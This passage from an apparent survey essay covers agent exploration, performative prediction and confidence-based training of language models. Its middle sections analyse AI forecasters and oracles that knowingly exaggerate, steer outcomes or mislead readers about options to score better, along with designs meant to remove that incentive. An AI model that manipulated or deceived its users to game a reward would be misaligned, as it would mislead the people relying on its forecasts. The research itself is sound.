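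One remedy is the "chicken rule". Before the agent compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would make it take the ten, so if its reasoning is consistent, no such proof can exist.

The chicken rule breaks the argument at the third step. To prove that it would take the five, the agent would first have to prove that the rule won't make it do something else. That would require proving that its own reasoning is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

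The chicken rule makes an agent take an action because it has proved that it won't, which is as weak a reason for acting as there could be. Unlike Thompson sampling, the rule has no downside for a consistent agent, because the agent never has to carry it out.

Another remedy is forced exploration, which adds occasional random actions, as epsilon-greedy does. An agent that takes the ten note 1% of the time can't prove that it never takes it, and it also learns that the note is worth 10. Forced exploration suits agents that learn from experience better than the chicken rule does, but the agent actually takes the forced actions, including any that lead into traps.

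### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem, which the agent foundations researcher Abram Demski has written about, shows that the chicken rule can fail. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely, 0 for staying put and −10 if the bridge collapses. A troll under the bridge will destroy it only if the agent crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent.

The agent, which follows the chicken rule, considers what would happen if it could prove that crossing leads to −10. If it crossed anyway, it must have proved either that crossing was better than staying, which would contradict the first proof, or that it wouldn't cross, which would make it cross under the chicken rule. Either way its reasoning would be inconsistent, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that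 crossing leads to −10, so it stays where it is.

The agent treats crossing as evidence that something is wrong with its own mind, just as the embedded agent took a new action to be evidence of a bad universe. The chicken rule doesn't help, because it applies only when the agent proves that it won't cross, and this agent has proved only that crossing would be a disaster.

A different troll can mislead an agent that uses forced exploration. This troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a forced experiment. Over 20 forced crossings, the agent sees 20 collapses and becomes steadily more confident that the bridge is dangerous, although the troll would leave the bridge alone if the agent crossed deliberately.

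The patient incumbent behaved much like this troll when it fought every occasional entry, so the example is less far-fetched than it may seem. In both cases, the experiments accurately show what happens to an agent that is experimenting. But the agent on the bank needs to know what would happen if it crossed for its ordinary reasons, and after 20 collapses it has no such reason to cross.

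## Forecasters whose predictions make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions may still be vulnerable to lock-in if people read its forecasts and respond to them. Even if it does nothing else that a troll or an incumbent could punish, publishing a forecast is an action in this case, because it affects the outcomes that the system later learns from.

King and Mertens (2023) define a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that makes itself true, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Machine learning researchers use a broader term, performative prediction, for any forecast that changes what it forecasts, including one that makes itself false. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success.

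### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that answers questions about the future. Its makers train it to be accurate, but its answers influence what people do. The machine can therefore become more accurate either by understanding the world better or by giving answers that bring about what they predict.

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that a prediction machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He imagines a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued but realises that saying so would make investors sell until the price was no longer too high. The analyst therefore looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Maxwell considers this search an extra step that an ordinary predictor has no reason to take. The predictor treats data about itself like any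 other data, and it can't use its own answer as an input before it has produced one.

Demski replied that a machine and the person using it can arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction without either of them searching for one. If someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts, their behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behaviour more regular still.

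Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that training favours simple models, and that a model would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Maxwell answered that training data usually contains nothing about the model. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the dispute depends on whether the predictor trains on a fixed set of past events or makes predictions, waits and then learns from what happened. In the second case, its predictions can affect the results it learns from, and training will favour predictions that come true for whatever reason. Maxwell agreed that this was possible but said he had the fixed data in mind.

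In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, he accepted that a predictor without any model of itself could still arrive at such a prediction. For example, its users might keep asking the same question while it learned how they had responded to its last answer.

Vanessa Kosoy's contribution to the discussion makes Demski's point with a small model. In each round the machine predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that A has a fixed rate that its predictions don't affect. It estimates this rate from past rounds and predicts A equally often. If it predicts B in a share f of rounds, B happens in a share

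f + 0.01 × (1 − f)

which is slightly more than f. The machine therefore raises its estimate for B, predicts B more often, and eventually predicts almost nothing else.

The pull towards B is very weak. For a machine that starts with a uniform prior, halving A's expected share takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds. In practice the machine stays near the rate its early luck produced. Two copies in identical worlds could settle on quite different rates, and each would have a long record that seemed to confirm its own rate. Neither copy has a model of itself, so Demski appears to be right that lock-in doesn't require one.

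### Two honest forecasts of a bank run

A machine that does understand its influence has a further reason to make some forecasts come true. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a shaky bank. The chance of a run is 50% if the published forecast is below 70%, but 99% if the forecast is 70% or more, because depositors panic.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out, and they treat this as the standard of honesty. Here there are two fixed points, 50% and 99%. The expected surprise is 1 bit at 50% and 0.08 bits at 99%, so a forecaster that minimises surprise publishes 99%, which is honest by this standard but very probably causes a run.

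The performative optimum is the forecast with the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is taken into account. In this example, it is also a fixed point.

Minimising surprise favours predictable outcomes, which can be good or bad. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected surprise is 0.97 bits at 60% and 0.47 bits at 10% and 90%. If the forecaster had to choose among these three, it would avoid 60% but have no preference between 10%, where a run is unlikely, and 90%, where it is likely.

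### When the best forecast is dishonest

A scoring rule scores a forecast against what happens. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster whose forecast doesn't affect the outcome maximises its expected score only by reporting its true belief. Scoring forecasts by their surprise, where less is better, is strictly proper, and so is the quadratic score, which penalises the squared error.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when forecasts have influence. Let f(p) be the true probability after the forecaster publishes p, and let G(p) be the expected score of p when p is correct. With two outcomes and a smooth scoring rule, the expected score of publishing p is

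G(p) + G′(p) × (f(p) − p)

A small increase in the forecast changes this score at the rate

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p)

At a fixed point the first part is zero, because f(p) equals p. The second part usually isn't zero, so the forecaster can raise its score by moving away from the honest forecast. If outcomes move in the same direction as forecasts, it gains by exaggerating, because an outcome is easier to predict when its probability is closer to 0 or 1.

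Suppose the chance of a run is 49% plus 0.3 times the forecast. The only honest forecast is 70%, with an expected surprise of 0.88 bits. A forecaster that minimises surprise publishes 79%, which raises the true chance to 73% and lowers the expected surprise to 0.86 bits. The forecaster knowingly overstates the chance by 6.6 percentage points.

For every strictly proper scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues prove, there are cases like this, in which the single fixed point is not the best forecast. They also prove that if chance picks the response f from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Their limit on the error with two outcomes is

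error ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p)

The error can therefore be large only if outcomes respond strongly to the forecast, or if the scoring rule rewards extreme outcomes much more than it penalises inaccuracy. When outcomes move by 0.3 points for each point the forecast moves, the error is at most 6.7 percentage points under the surprise score and 15 under the quadratic score.

With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, but such rules weight accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error in the last example to one point, the exponential rule in the paper would weight accuracy near two thirds about 150 times as heavily as accuracy near one half, so a model trained with it might be poor at forecasting even chances. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule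 can make the error arbitrarily small.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five outcomes. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast was on average 0.10 away from the truth, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are 1.41 apart. These were toy worlds, so the average is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a real market.

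In some situations no forecast can be honest, because making any forecast leads to a different probability from the one it states. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 70% or less is too low because the patient doesn't get the extra care, and a higher forecast is too high because the patient does. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that still denies the patient extra care. Its expected surprise is 0.64 bits, compared with at least 1.49 bits for any forecast that would secure the care.

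### Taking away the incentive to steer

The forecaster steers the outcome because it chooses its forecast and the resulting probability together. A designer can instead make it treat the probability as given. The forecaster then publishes a forecast, sees how often the event happens, and moves its forecast towards that rate without considering how the move will change the rate. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this process leaves only the fixed points unchanged.

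The exaggerated forecast of 79% does not make itself true. When depositors respond to it, the chance of a run is 73%, so the forecaster lowers the forecast to 73%, then to 71%, and ends at 70%.

The paper also presents the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast, and the other chooses a probability that matches the world's response to it. If both choose at the same time, the equilibria are the fixed points. If the forecaster chooses first and anticipates the response, the result is the performative optimum.

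Without the incentive, the forecaster no longer prefers one fixed point to another, but it can still lock into one. In the example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable because any small departure from it grows. The newspaper ends up at 99% from any starting forecast of 70% or more. It then sees runs 99% of the time and has no reason to publish anything else. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, it never finds out what a forecast of 50% would have done.

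The process may also fail to settle. In the intensive care unit, the forecast would swing back and forth across 70%. More generally, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that people respond to each new model, so its owner has to retrain it and meanwhile keeps using a model that no longer fits.

Designers also cannot be sure they have removed the incentive. Hudson warns that it could return if a model learned to search for high-scoring forecasts, or if developers kept the models that scored best.

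### Forecasters that compete

Hudson's remedy is a game between forecasters. It builds on forecasting what would happen under each action the reader might take. Such a forecast can't change the outcome of a given action, but it can change which action the reader takes.

In an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, a good result has a probability of 50% under one action and 25% under another. An honest forecaster leads the reader to choose the better action and expects 1 bit of surprise. A forecaster that falsely gives the better action a 20% chance leads the reader to choose the worse one, and expects only 0.81 bits. Because nobody then takes the better action, no outcome can show that its forecast was false.

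Hudson asks two or more forecasters the same questions and scores each by subtracting the others' average score from its own. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the reader towards a predictable action, because that helps the others just as much. If one forecaster makes the better action look worse than it is, another can forecast it honestly, get the reader to take it, and score higher. Hudson proves that when the reader relies on the most favourable forecast for each action, every equilibrium leads to the best action. In toy experiments, training on this kind of score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

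Competition removes a reason for the forecasters to deceive, but it doesn't correct a false belief they share. The proof assumes that they know the true probabilities. If both wrongly believed that the better action had a 20% chance, neither would expect to gain by correcting the other, and the reader would never take that action.

A reader who sometimes chose actions at random would test such a belief. Hudson cites a proof that even a single forecaster will be honest if every action has some chance of being taken. He objects that people often can't commit to taking an action at random if it is bad enough, and that rarely taken actions provide little training data.

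### Hiding some forecasts at random

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use chance differently. An oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions, and they assume the worst about it, that it would manipulate its readers if that brought a higher reward. Their design has four steps:

1. The oracle produces a forecast.
2. With a small probability, the system hides the forecast from everyone.
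3. If it hides the forecast, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
4. If it doesn't, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best answer is therefore its honest estimate of what will happen if the forecast stays hidden, which the forecast cannot affect. If the bank has a 50% chance of a run when no forecast appears, predicting 99% would not increase the oracle's expected reward. Hiding predictions also corrects the data, so Kosoy's machine would learn the true rate of A if it learned only from rounds in which nobody saw its prediction.

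The published forecast can still be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network published a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 when the network published a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have made itself true. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where its forecast was hidden, but not in rounds where it was published.

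Readers sometimes want this kind of error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should ideally prevent itself from coming true. Suppose the hospital gives no extra care when a forecast is hidden. The oracle learns that 90% of these patients die and publishes that figure. The hospital then provides extra care, which reduces the risk to 20%.

But the hospital gets this knowledge by leaving some patients without care that would probably have saved them. The data also comes slowly, since 100 useful results take about 10,000 rounds if the system hides one forecast in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the automatic process must be able to check the answer. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment in the hidden rounds. Users also can't ask another oracle the same question when the first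 answer is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

A hidden round removes the influence of only one forecast. If last month's published forecast made depositors withdraw their money, those withdrawals still affect the outcome of this month's hidden round.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which forecasts are hidden only inside the oracle's model of the world. Maxwell's follow-up similarly suggests asking for forecasts on the assumption that everyone will ignore them. Both avoid the drawbacks of real hidden rounds but lose the evidence those rounds would provide, so if the oracle is wrong about what happens without its forecasts, its observations won't reveal the error.

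### Why noise is different

Adding random noise to published forecasts does not achieve the same result if the noise is too small. Suppose the newspaper has settled on 99% and varies each forecast by up to ten points. Every forecast is still above 70%, so depositors still panic, and the newspaper doesn't learn what would happen if it published a calmer forecast.

Larger noise does reach them. Suppose the newspaper draws 5% of its forecasts uniformly from the whole range. The forecast is below 70% in 3.5% of all rounds, and half of those rounds have a run. If the newspaper ignores its own influence, it sees runs in about 97% of all rounds, so its forecast stays at 97%.

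If the newspaper records each forecast along with the outcome, it learns that both 50% and 99% would come true. A forecaster that minimises surprise would then choose 99% deliberately. Noise therefore provides evidence about how forecasts influence outcomes. Evidence about what happens without that influence comes from hidden forecasts. Noise can also do harm, because the same rule would set off a panic in 1.5% of rounds if the newspaper had settled on 50%.

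The same difference matters when a forecast decides who gets an opportunity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes fraud detection models that lead banks to turn away genuine applicants, which can bias the data for later models. It also reports that models trained on the results of earlier models rely more and more on the majority population. A bank can't see how someone it rejected would have used the account, so it can't test its suspicion. It could find out by hiding the scores of a few applicants at random and opening accounts for them anyway, though this would let in some fraud. Adding a little noise to the scores would mostly admit people near the cut-off, and the bank would still reject the genuine applicants whom the model rated most likely to commit fraud.

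## Recalibration: learners that lower their own confidence

A bank that opens accounts for a few rejected applicants gets the evidence it was missing, but if its fraud model is based on ten years of records, a few new cases will hardly change it. Recalibration, which lowers the model's confidence, would make them count for more. A learner can recalibrate by learning faster after a surprise, forgetting old evidence at a steady rate, or replacing its model of the world when that model fails.

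### Learning faster after a surprise

*Balancing New against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2018) starts from the problem that the usual measure of surprise ignores whether a learner expected something else. Suppose two colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One gives the first candidate a 75% chance and the second 25%. The other has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If the second candidate gets the job, both colleagues have a surprise of 2 bits, but only the first expected someone else.

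Their alternative, confidence-corrected surprise, compares the learner with a newcomer who has no opinion and sees only the latest observation:

S = D_KL[current belief ‖ newcomer's belief]

A newcomer who saw that the lamp in room B was on would give "flickers" a probability of one third. The lamp agent, which starts by giving it 0.9, would have a corrected surprise of 1.02 bits. An agent that starts with even odds would have a corrected surprise of only 0.08 bits.

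The learner then updates in three steps:

1. It computes S.
2. It limits how far its belief may move. The limit is a share mS/(1 + mS) of the divergence between the newcomer's belief and its own, where m is its willingness to change its mind.
3. Within that limit, it adopts the belief that would make the same observation least surprising if it happened again.

The new belief is proportional to

(probability of the observation)^γ × (old belief)^(1 − γ)

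The limit determines γ, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the learner ignores the observation, and at 1 it discards everything it knew before.

With m set to 0.1, as in the 2016 preprint of *Balancing New Against Old Information*, one visit to B would lower the lamp agent's belief in "flickers" from 0.90 to 0.78, compared with 0.82 under Bayesian updating. The difference is much larger for a stubborn agent. If the agent gave "always on" a one-in-a-million chance, seeing the lamp lit once would raise that to 8%, compared with two in a million under Bayes' rule.

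Faraji and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks. In one, a learner estimates an average from noisy readings with a standard deviation of 4, and the average jumps without warning about every 15 steps. The learner closes a share γ of the gap between its estimate and each new reading. This share is 22% for a reading 4 units away and 75% for one 20 units away. The rule produced smaller errors than any fixed learning rate. It did slightly worse than a method that approximates the best Bayesian solution, though the difference was significant only when jumps were very rare. The Bayesian method also requires knowing or estimating how often the average jumps, which the rule does not.

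The other task used two mazes made of the same 16 rooms in different arrangements. The learner, which was not told that there were two mazes, spent about 200 steps in one before the world switched to the other. An ordinary Bayesian learner became steadily more certain and ended up with a map that averaged the two mazes and matched neither. With the surprise rule, the learner's map resembled the current maze within 100 steps of a switch. This learner reached a given accuracy in under 1,000 steps, ten times faster than a method designed for mazes that switch, although that method was more accurate in the long run.

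In both tasks, the learner's beliefs had no effect on what evidence it received. In the maze task, a door opened at random at each step and the learner went through it. Faraji and colleagues say that they studied passive observers, so their results show how to use surprising evidence but not how to get it.

They acknowledge that the rule also has a drawback in stable worlds, because it always leaves some uncertainty so that the learner can still notice a change. The lamp agent's belief in "flickers" would never fall below the newcomer's one third, however often it found the lamp in B on. B's expected surprise would therefore never fall below 0.65 bits, and the agent would go back to A even after a thousand visits to B. The Bayesian agent needs six visits to prefer B.

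A learner that knows how often its world changes can do better. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) shows that exact Bayesian updating in such a world mixes the old belief with a fresh start. If c is the chance of a change at each step, the weight on the fresh start is

γ = cS / (1 − c + cS)

where S is now the probability a newcomer gave the observation divided by the probability the learner gave it. Suppose a learner is sure that a lamp is on 90% of the time and finds it off. A newcomer would have given this 50% and the learner gave it 10%, so S is 5. If changes happen in 1% of steps, the fresh start gets a weight of 5%. If they happen in 10% of steps, it gets 36%.

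### Forgetting at a steady rate

A learner can also discount old evidence in every round, even when nothing surprising happens. If it multiplies its past counts by 0.99 each round, an observation from 100 rounds ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out that a Bayesian learner that models the world as drifting does something similar without a separate discounting rule.

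*BAM* (2022) used options that switched between a high and a low payoff at different times, so an option that had been poor could become the best. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which does not forget old data, kept growing more certain, stopped tracking the current payoffs and incurred a large penalty.

*Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) combines Thompson sampling with forgetting, which makes the learner less certain about any option it has stopped taking. In a later version, *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023), the learner's draws for an option have a standard deviation of 1/√N, up to a fixed limit, where N is the discounted number of trials. With a discount of 0.99, an option with N = 25 goes from a standard deviation of 0.20 to 0.33 after 100 rounds without a trial, which makes a high draw more likely.

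Forgetting works here because Thompson sampling tries options it is uncertain about. After one loss, the learner with two options estimates that option 2 pays a third of the time. As it forgets the loss, the estimate rises towards one half but never exceeds it, and the learner knows that option 1 pays exactly half the time. A greedy learner therefore stays with option 1 forever, while a Thompson sampler's chance of trying option 2 rises from 25% to almost 50%. Forgetting returns a learner to its starting opinion, so it helps only if that opinion and the learner's way of choosing would lead it to try the other option.

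### Noticing that learning has stopped

An agent that repeats a safe action gets few surprises, so most surprise-based rules don't trigger a change in its behaviour. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that can serve as a warning when nothing new appears. It applies to a system that chooses inputs and observes outputs, such as a robot that picks experiments. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. The measure is the change in estimated mutual information after m new observations are added to the first n.

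The estimate tends to rise with more data even when nothing has changed, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much change to expect. If there are far more possible inputs and outputs than observations, and m is much smaller than n, the change should lie within

log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n + m)/(n + m)

with probability at least 1 − ρ. When there are few possible outputs, a different first term replaces log((n + m)/n).

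A change below this range means that learning has stalled or gone backwards. If the inputs have become less varied, the system is probably repeating itself, so it explores more. If the outputs have become harder to predict from the inputs, there is more noise or the process has changed. The system then splits its data into an older and a newer set, continues with both, and drops whichever first triggers the same alarm again. This lets it discard either the older data as outdated or the recent data as an anomaly. A change above the range can mean a real discovery, but it can also mean that the system is exploring too aggressively to check what it finds, in which case it explores less. When changes in the inputs and in predictability both contribute, the system uses a weighted coin toss to choose which to address.

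Wang and colleagues first tested the measure on a simple function that returns the last digit of a whole number. The system started with 100 examples between 0 and 30. The measure stayed within its range during ordinary exploration up to 100. It fell below that range when the system observed the number 7 another hundred times, and also when the system explored new numbers but received random digits as answers. The measure thus detected both too much repetition and exploration that taught the system nothing. Standard measures of surprise fluctuated or drifted in these tests and gave no clear threshold for action.

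The alarm for repetition can be slow to trigger. If the first 100 examples cover the ten digits evenly, and the estimate comes straight from the counts, it takes 96 repeats of the digit 7 to cross the lower limit.

The second test used a simulated pollution map with 2,500 squares. Ten sensors took readings at each of 450 time steps, and a new source of pollution appeared every 50 steps. Wang and colleagues added their policy to four existing ways of choosing where to measure. They also tried a simpler remedy, which discarded all earlier data whenever accumulated surprise passed a threshold.

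| Method for choosing locations | Error without recalibration | Error with full resets | Error with the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to ordinary surprise | 6.64 | 19.98 | 1.60 |
| Reacts to changes in belief | 2.79 | 14.78 | 0.87 |
| Seeks uncertain and representative places | 2.02 | 75.63 | 1.53 |
| Seeks places where models disagree | 2.07 | 35.67 | 1.49 |

The policy reduced the error by between 24% and 76%, and it still beat the unaided methods when they had 25 readings per step instead of ten. The full resets made the results much worse because they left too little data to draw a map. But they were a weak comparison because ordinary data could set them off. Four readings in a row that each had a 50% chance were enough to pass the threshold. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of changing where the sensors look from the benefit of discarding old data.

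For the lamp agent, the alarm would come too late or not at all. The measure can detect that a system has started exploring less, but not that it has never explored. If the agent has only ever been in A, its input has never varied, so the mutual information between room and lamp is zero. It stays at zero after another hundred steps in A, and zero is within the normal range for a system with two outputs.

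### Replacing the model

Faster learning and forgetting don't add hypotheses that the agent has never considered. *Unintended Consequences* describes agents that can adopt such a hypothesis. Each agent has a belief about which causal model of the world is true, and a set of fallback beliefs that it turns to if it observes something it had considered impossible. It doesn't plan for this switch, because it gives such an observation a probability of zero.

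In one of the paper's examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. His model leaves out the possibility that people will breed snakes, so he is certain that the snake population will fall. It rises instead, because people breed cobras for the bounty and some escape. The governor replaces his model with one that includes breeding and cancels the bounty.

In another example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe's model predicts. The tribe is as certain as the governor and just as wrong. His policy produced an outcome that his model ruled out, but the ritual will never contradict the tribe's model. The paper proves that in a world without chance, an agent whose initial set of models includes the true one always reaches a steady state, in which its best action no longer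 changes its beliefs. The agent can still hold a false belief in that state, as the tribe does.

Replacement is harder to trigger when a model allows for chance. A lamp agent that has ruled out "always on" would keep its model even after finding the lamp in B on twenty times in a row, because a flickering lamp could produce that run. A rule that replaced models after sufficiently improbable evidence would replace this one, but it would sometimes discard a true model after an unlucky run.

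The paper also shows that an agent can remain wrong without settling on one model. In its example, an agent chooses between two actions that each pay off half the time. The agent considers only two models. One says the first action pays off 75% of the time and the second 50%, and the other says the reverse. Whichever action the agent takes, the results fit the model that favours the other action, so it switches. It keeps switching forever because every result is possible under both models. The agent explores both actions thoroughly, but both of its models are wrong, and nothing it observes makes it consider others.

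The variant of the model in which an agent allows for unforeseeable discoveries gives it a reason to explore before anything has gone wrong. The agent values an action at

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × ordinary value

where ξ is its estimate of the chance of such a discovery, and v* is its guess at what the discovery would be worth. Suppose the ritual is worth 9 a day to the tribe and each day counts 90% as much as the one before, so the ritual is worth 90 in total. The tribe expects a day without it to be worth nothing, after which it could resume, so skipping one day has an ordinary value of 81. If the tribe guesses that a discovery would be worth 180, it will skip a day once ξ is above 9%. If it guesses 100, ξ has to be above 47%.

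Unlike information gain, this motive can influence an agent that is certain of its model. But the tribe has no evidence for either number. If its estimate of ξ for skipping the ritual starts too low, the tribe never skips the ritual, which is the only way to correct the estimate.

### Recalibration in the two rooms

The lamp agent in room A can't benefit from learning faster after a surprise. It is surprised whenever the lamp there is off, but that gives it no evidence about B, so it never revises its belief about B, however fast it learns.

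Forgetting changes the belief without a visit, but at even odds B's expected surprise is still 0.81 bits, above A's 0.47. It would fall below A's only if the agent gave "flickers" a probability under 0.2. For that, the agent would have to become fairly confident of the opposite, which can't happen just by losing confidence. An agent that considered every rate for the lamp equally likely would expect a full bit of surprise in B and have even less reason to go.

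In this example, then, recalibration needs a separate reason to visit B. It can make such a reason much more effective:

| Reason to visit B | "Flickers" at 0.9 | "Flickers" at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity: weight on information needed for a visit | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Planning ahead: steps needed to make a visit worthwhile | 31 | 7 |
| Thompson sampling: chance of drawing "always on" | 10% | 50% |

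With even odds, the information gain from the first visit rises from 0.09 to 0.31 bits, which explains most of the improvement for the curious agent. An agent that takes occasional random steps reaches B equally often whatever it believes, so recalibration helps it only after it arrives, by reducing the number of visits it needs.

### When the surprise comes to the agent

Recalibration can work alone if the world changes where the agent already is. Suppose the agent has visited A 1,000 times and found the lamp on in 900 of them, and the lamp then starts to flicker at random, on half the time. The agent's average surprise jumps from 0.47 to 1.74 bits per step. As its estimate of the lamp's rate falls towards 50%, the surprise it expects in A rises towards 1 bit. Once the estimate drops below 55%, that exceeds the 0.99 bits it expects in B, so it goes to B and finds the lamp there always on.

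How soon this happens depends on recalibration. An agent that weights all its observations equally needs about 7,000 more steps in A before its estimate falls far enough. One that discounts old observations by 1% per step needs about 210.

The same agent would miss a change in the other room. If the lamp in B really had flickered at first but later stayed on permanently, the agent in A would still see A's lamp on 90% of the time. It would discount its old evidence about B but have no new evidence to replace it.

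## Language models trained to be certain

The agent in room A missed the change in B because no evidence from B reached it. Some recent methods for training language models use no outside evidence. They reward a model for being sure of its answers, whether or not the answers are right.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In its original training, it learns to predict text that people wrote, and training corrects confident wrong predictions because they produce a lot of surprise. Entropy minimisation instead rewards the model for having little uncertainty about its own next token, so a model could earn the highest possible reward by answering "7" to every question with complete certainty.

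A language model trained to be certain minimises expected surprise in the strict sense, because each token it chooses is also the next thing it reads. But it avoids surprise only at its own words, whereas SMiRL's agents had to deal with events in their environment, such as falling blocks and fireballs.

Suppose a model has narrowed each question down to two answers, one of them right, and gives its top answer a probability of 60%. Training it to be certain makes it always give that answer. This raises its accuracy from 54% to 70% if the top answer is right for 70% of the questions, but lowers it from 48% to 40% if the top answer is right for only 40%. The reward rises by the same amount in both cases. Trying the other answer at random wouldn't help, because its reward would also depend only on how certain the model was.

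### Gains without an answer key

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assumed that a capable model's most probable answer is usually right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 35,000 mathematics problems without giving it the answers. Its average score on five sets of test problems rose from 24.9% to 42.9%.

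By comparison, GRPO, a standard method that does use an answer key, reached 42.1%. It samples several answers to each question, checks them, and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. RLOO, a similar standard method that also uses an answer key, reached 43.9%. On coding problems, with a different model, entropy minimisation raised the average from 22.3% to 27.0%, compared with 25.4% for GRPO and 27.5% for RLOO.

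Agarwal and colleagues also lowered the entropy of each prediction while a model was answering, without training it. They stopped at a minimum entropy so that the model didn't always choose the most likely token. With this method, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 10.7% of the full problems on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, up from 4.6%.

They report that Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, gained less from the method, and that a Qwen model gained nothing on a task about individual people's values. They also used results on a separate validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run. This is normal practice, but it would hide any later decline. If those results were scores against known answers, the method did have some outside feedback.

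Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used nearly the same reward, the negative of the average entropy per token. They tested six models on school and competition mathematics and on graduate-level science questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

The models may have improved only by learning to put their answers in the required format. To test this, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correct format alone, which brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 15.6% on AIME. They also tried rewarding answers at random. Averaged over the five tests, the model scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards and 57.7% with the entropy reward. About a third of the gain therefore did not depend on a meaningful reward.

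For four of the five tests, the models trained on the test questions without seeing the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on it rose only from 90.6% to 91.1%, while a weaker model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved from 38.1% to 49.2%.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 13,440 trained models, reports that ten training steps on a single unlabelled example produced gains comparable to those from thousands of examples with carefully designed rewards. Ten steps on one example can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the gains probably come from abilities the models already had but did not use reliably.

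### Where the gains stop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, kept training for longer. They trained five models on 7,500 competition problems, using three rewards for certainty. One of these, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. With that reward, the models' scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, changed as follows:

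| Model | Before training | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended up worse than they started. The one that kept improving had already been trained heavily on mathematics, like the model behind Agarwal and colleagues' best results. The other two rewards made Qwen2.5-3B break down completely within 40 steps.

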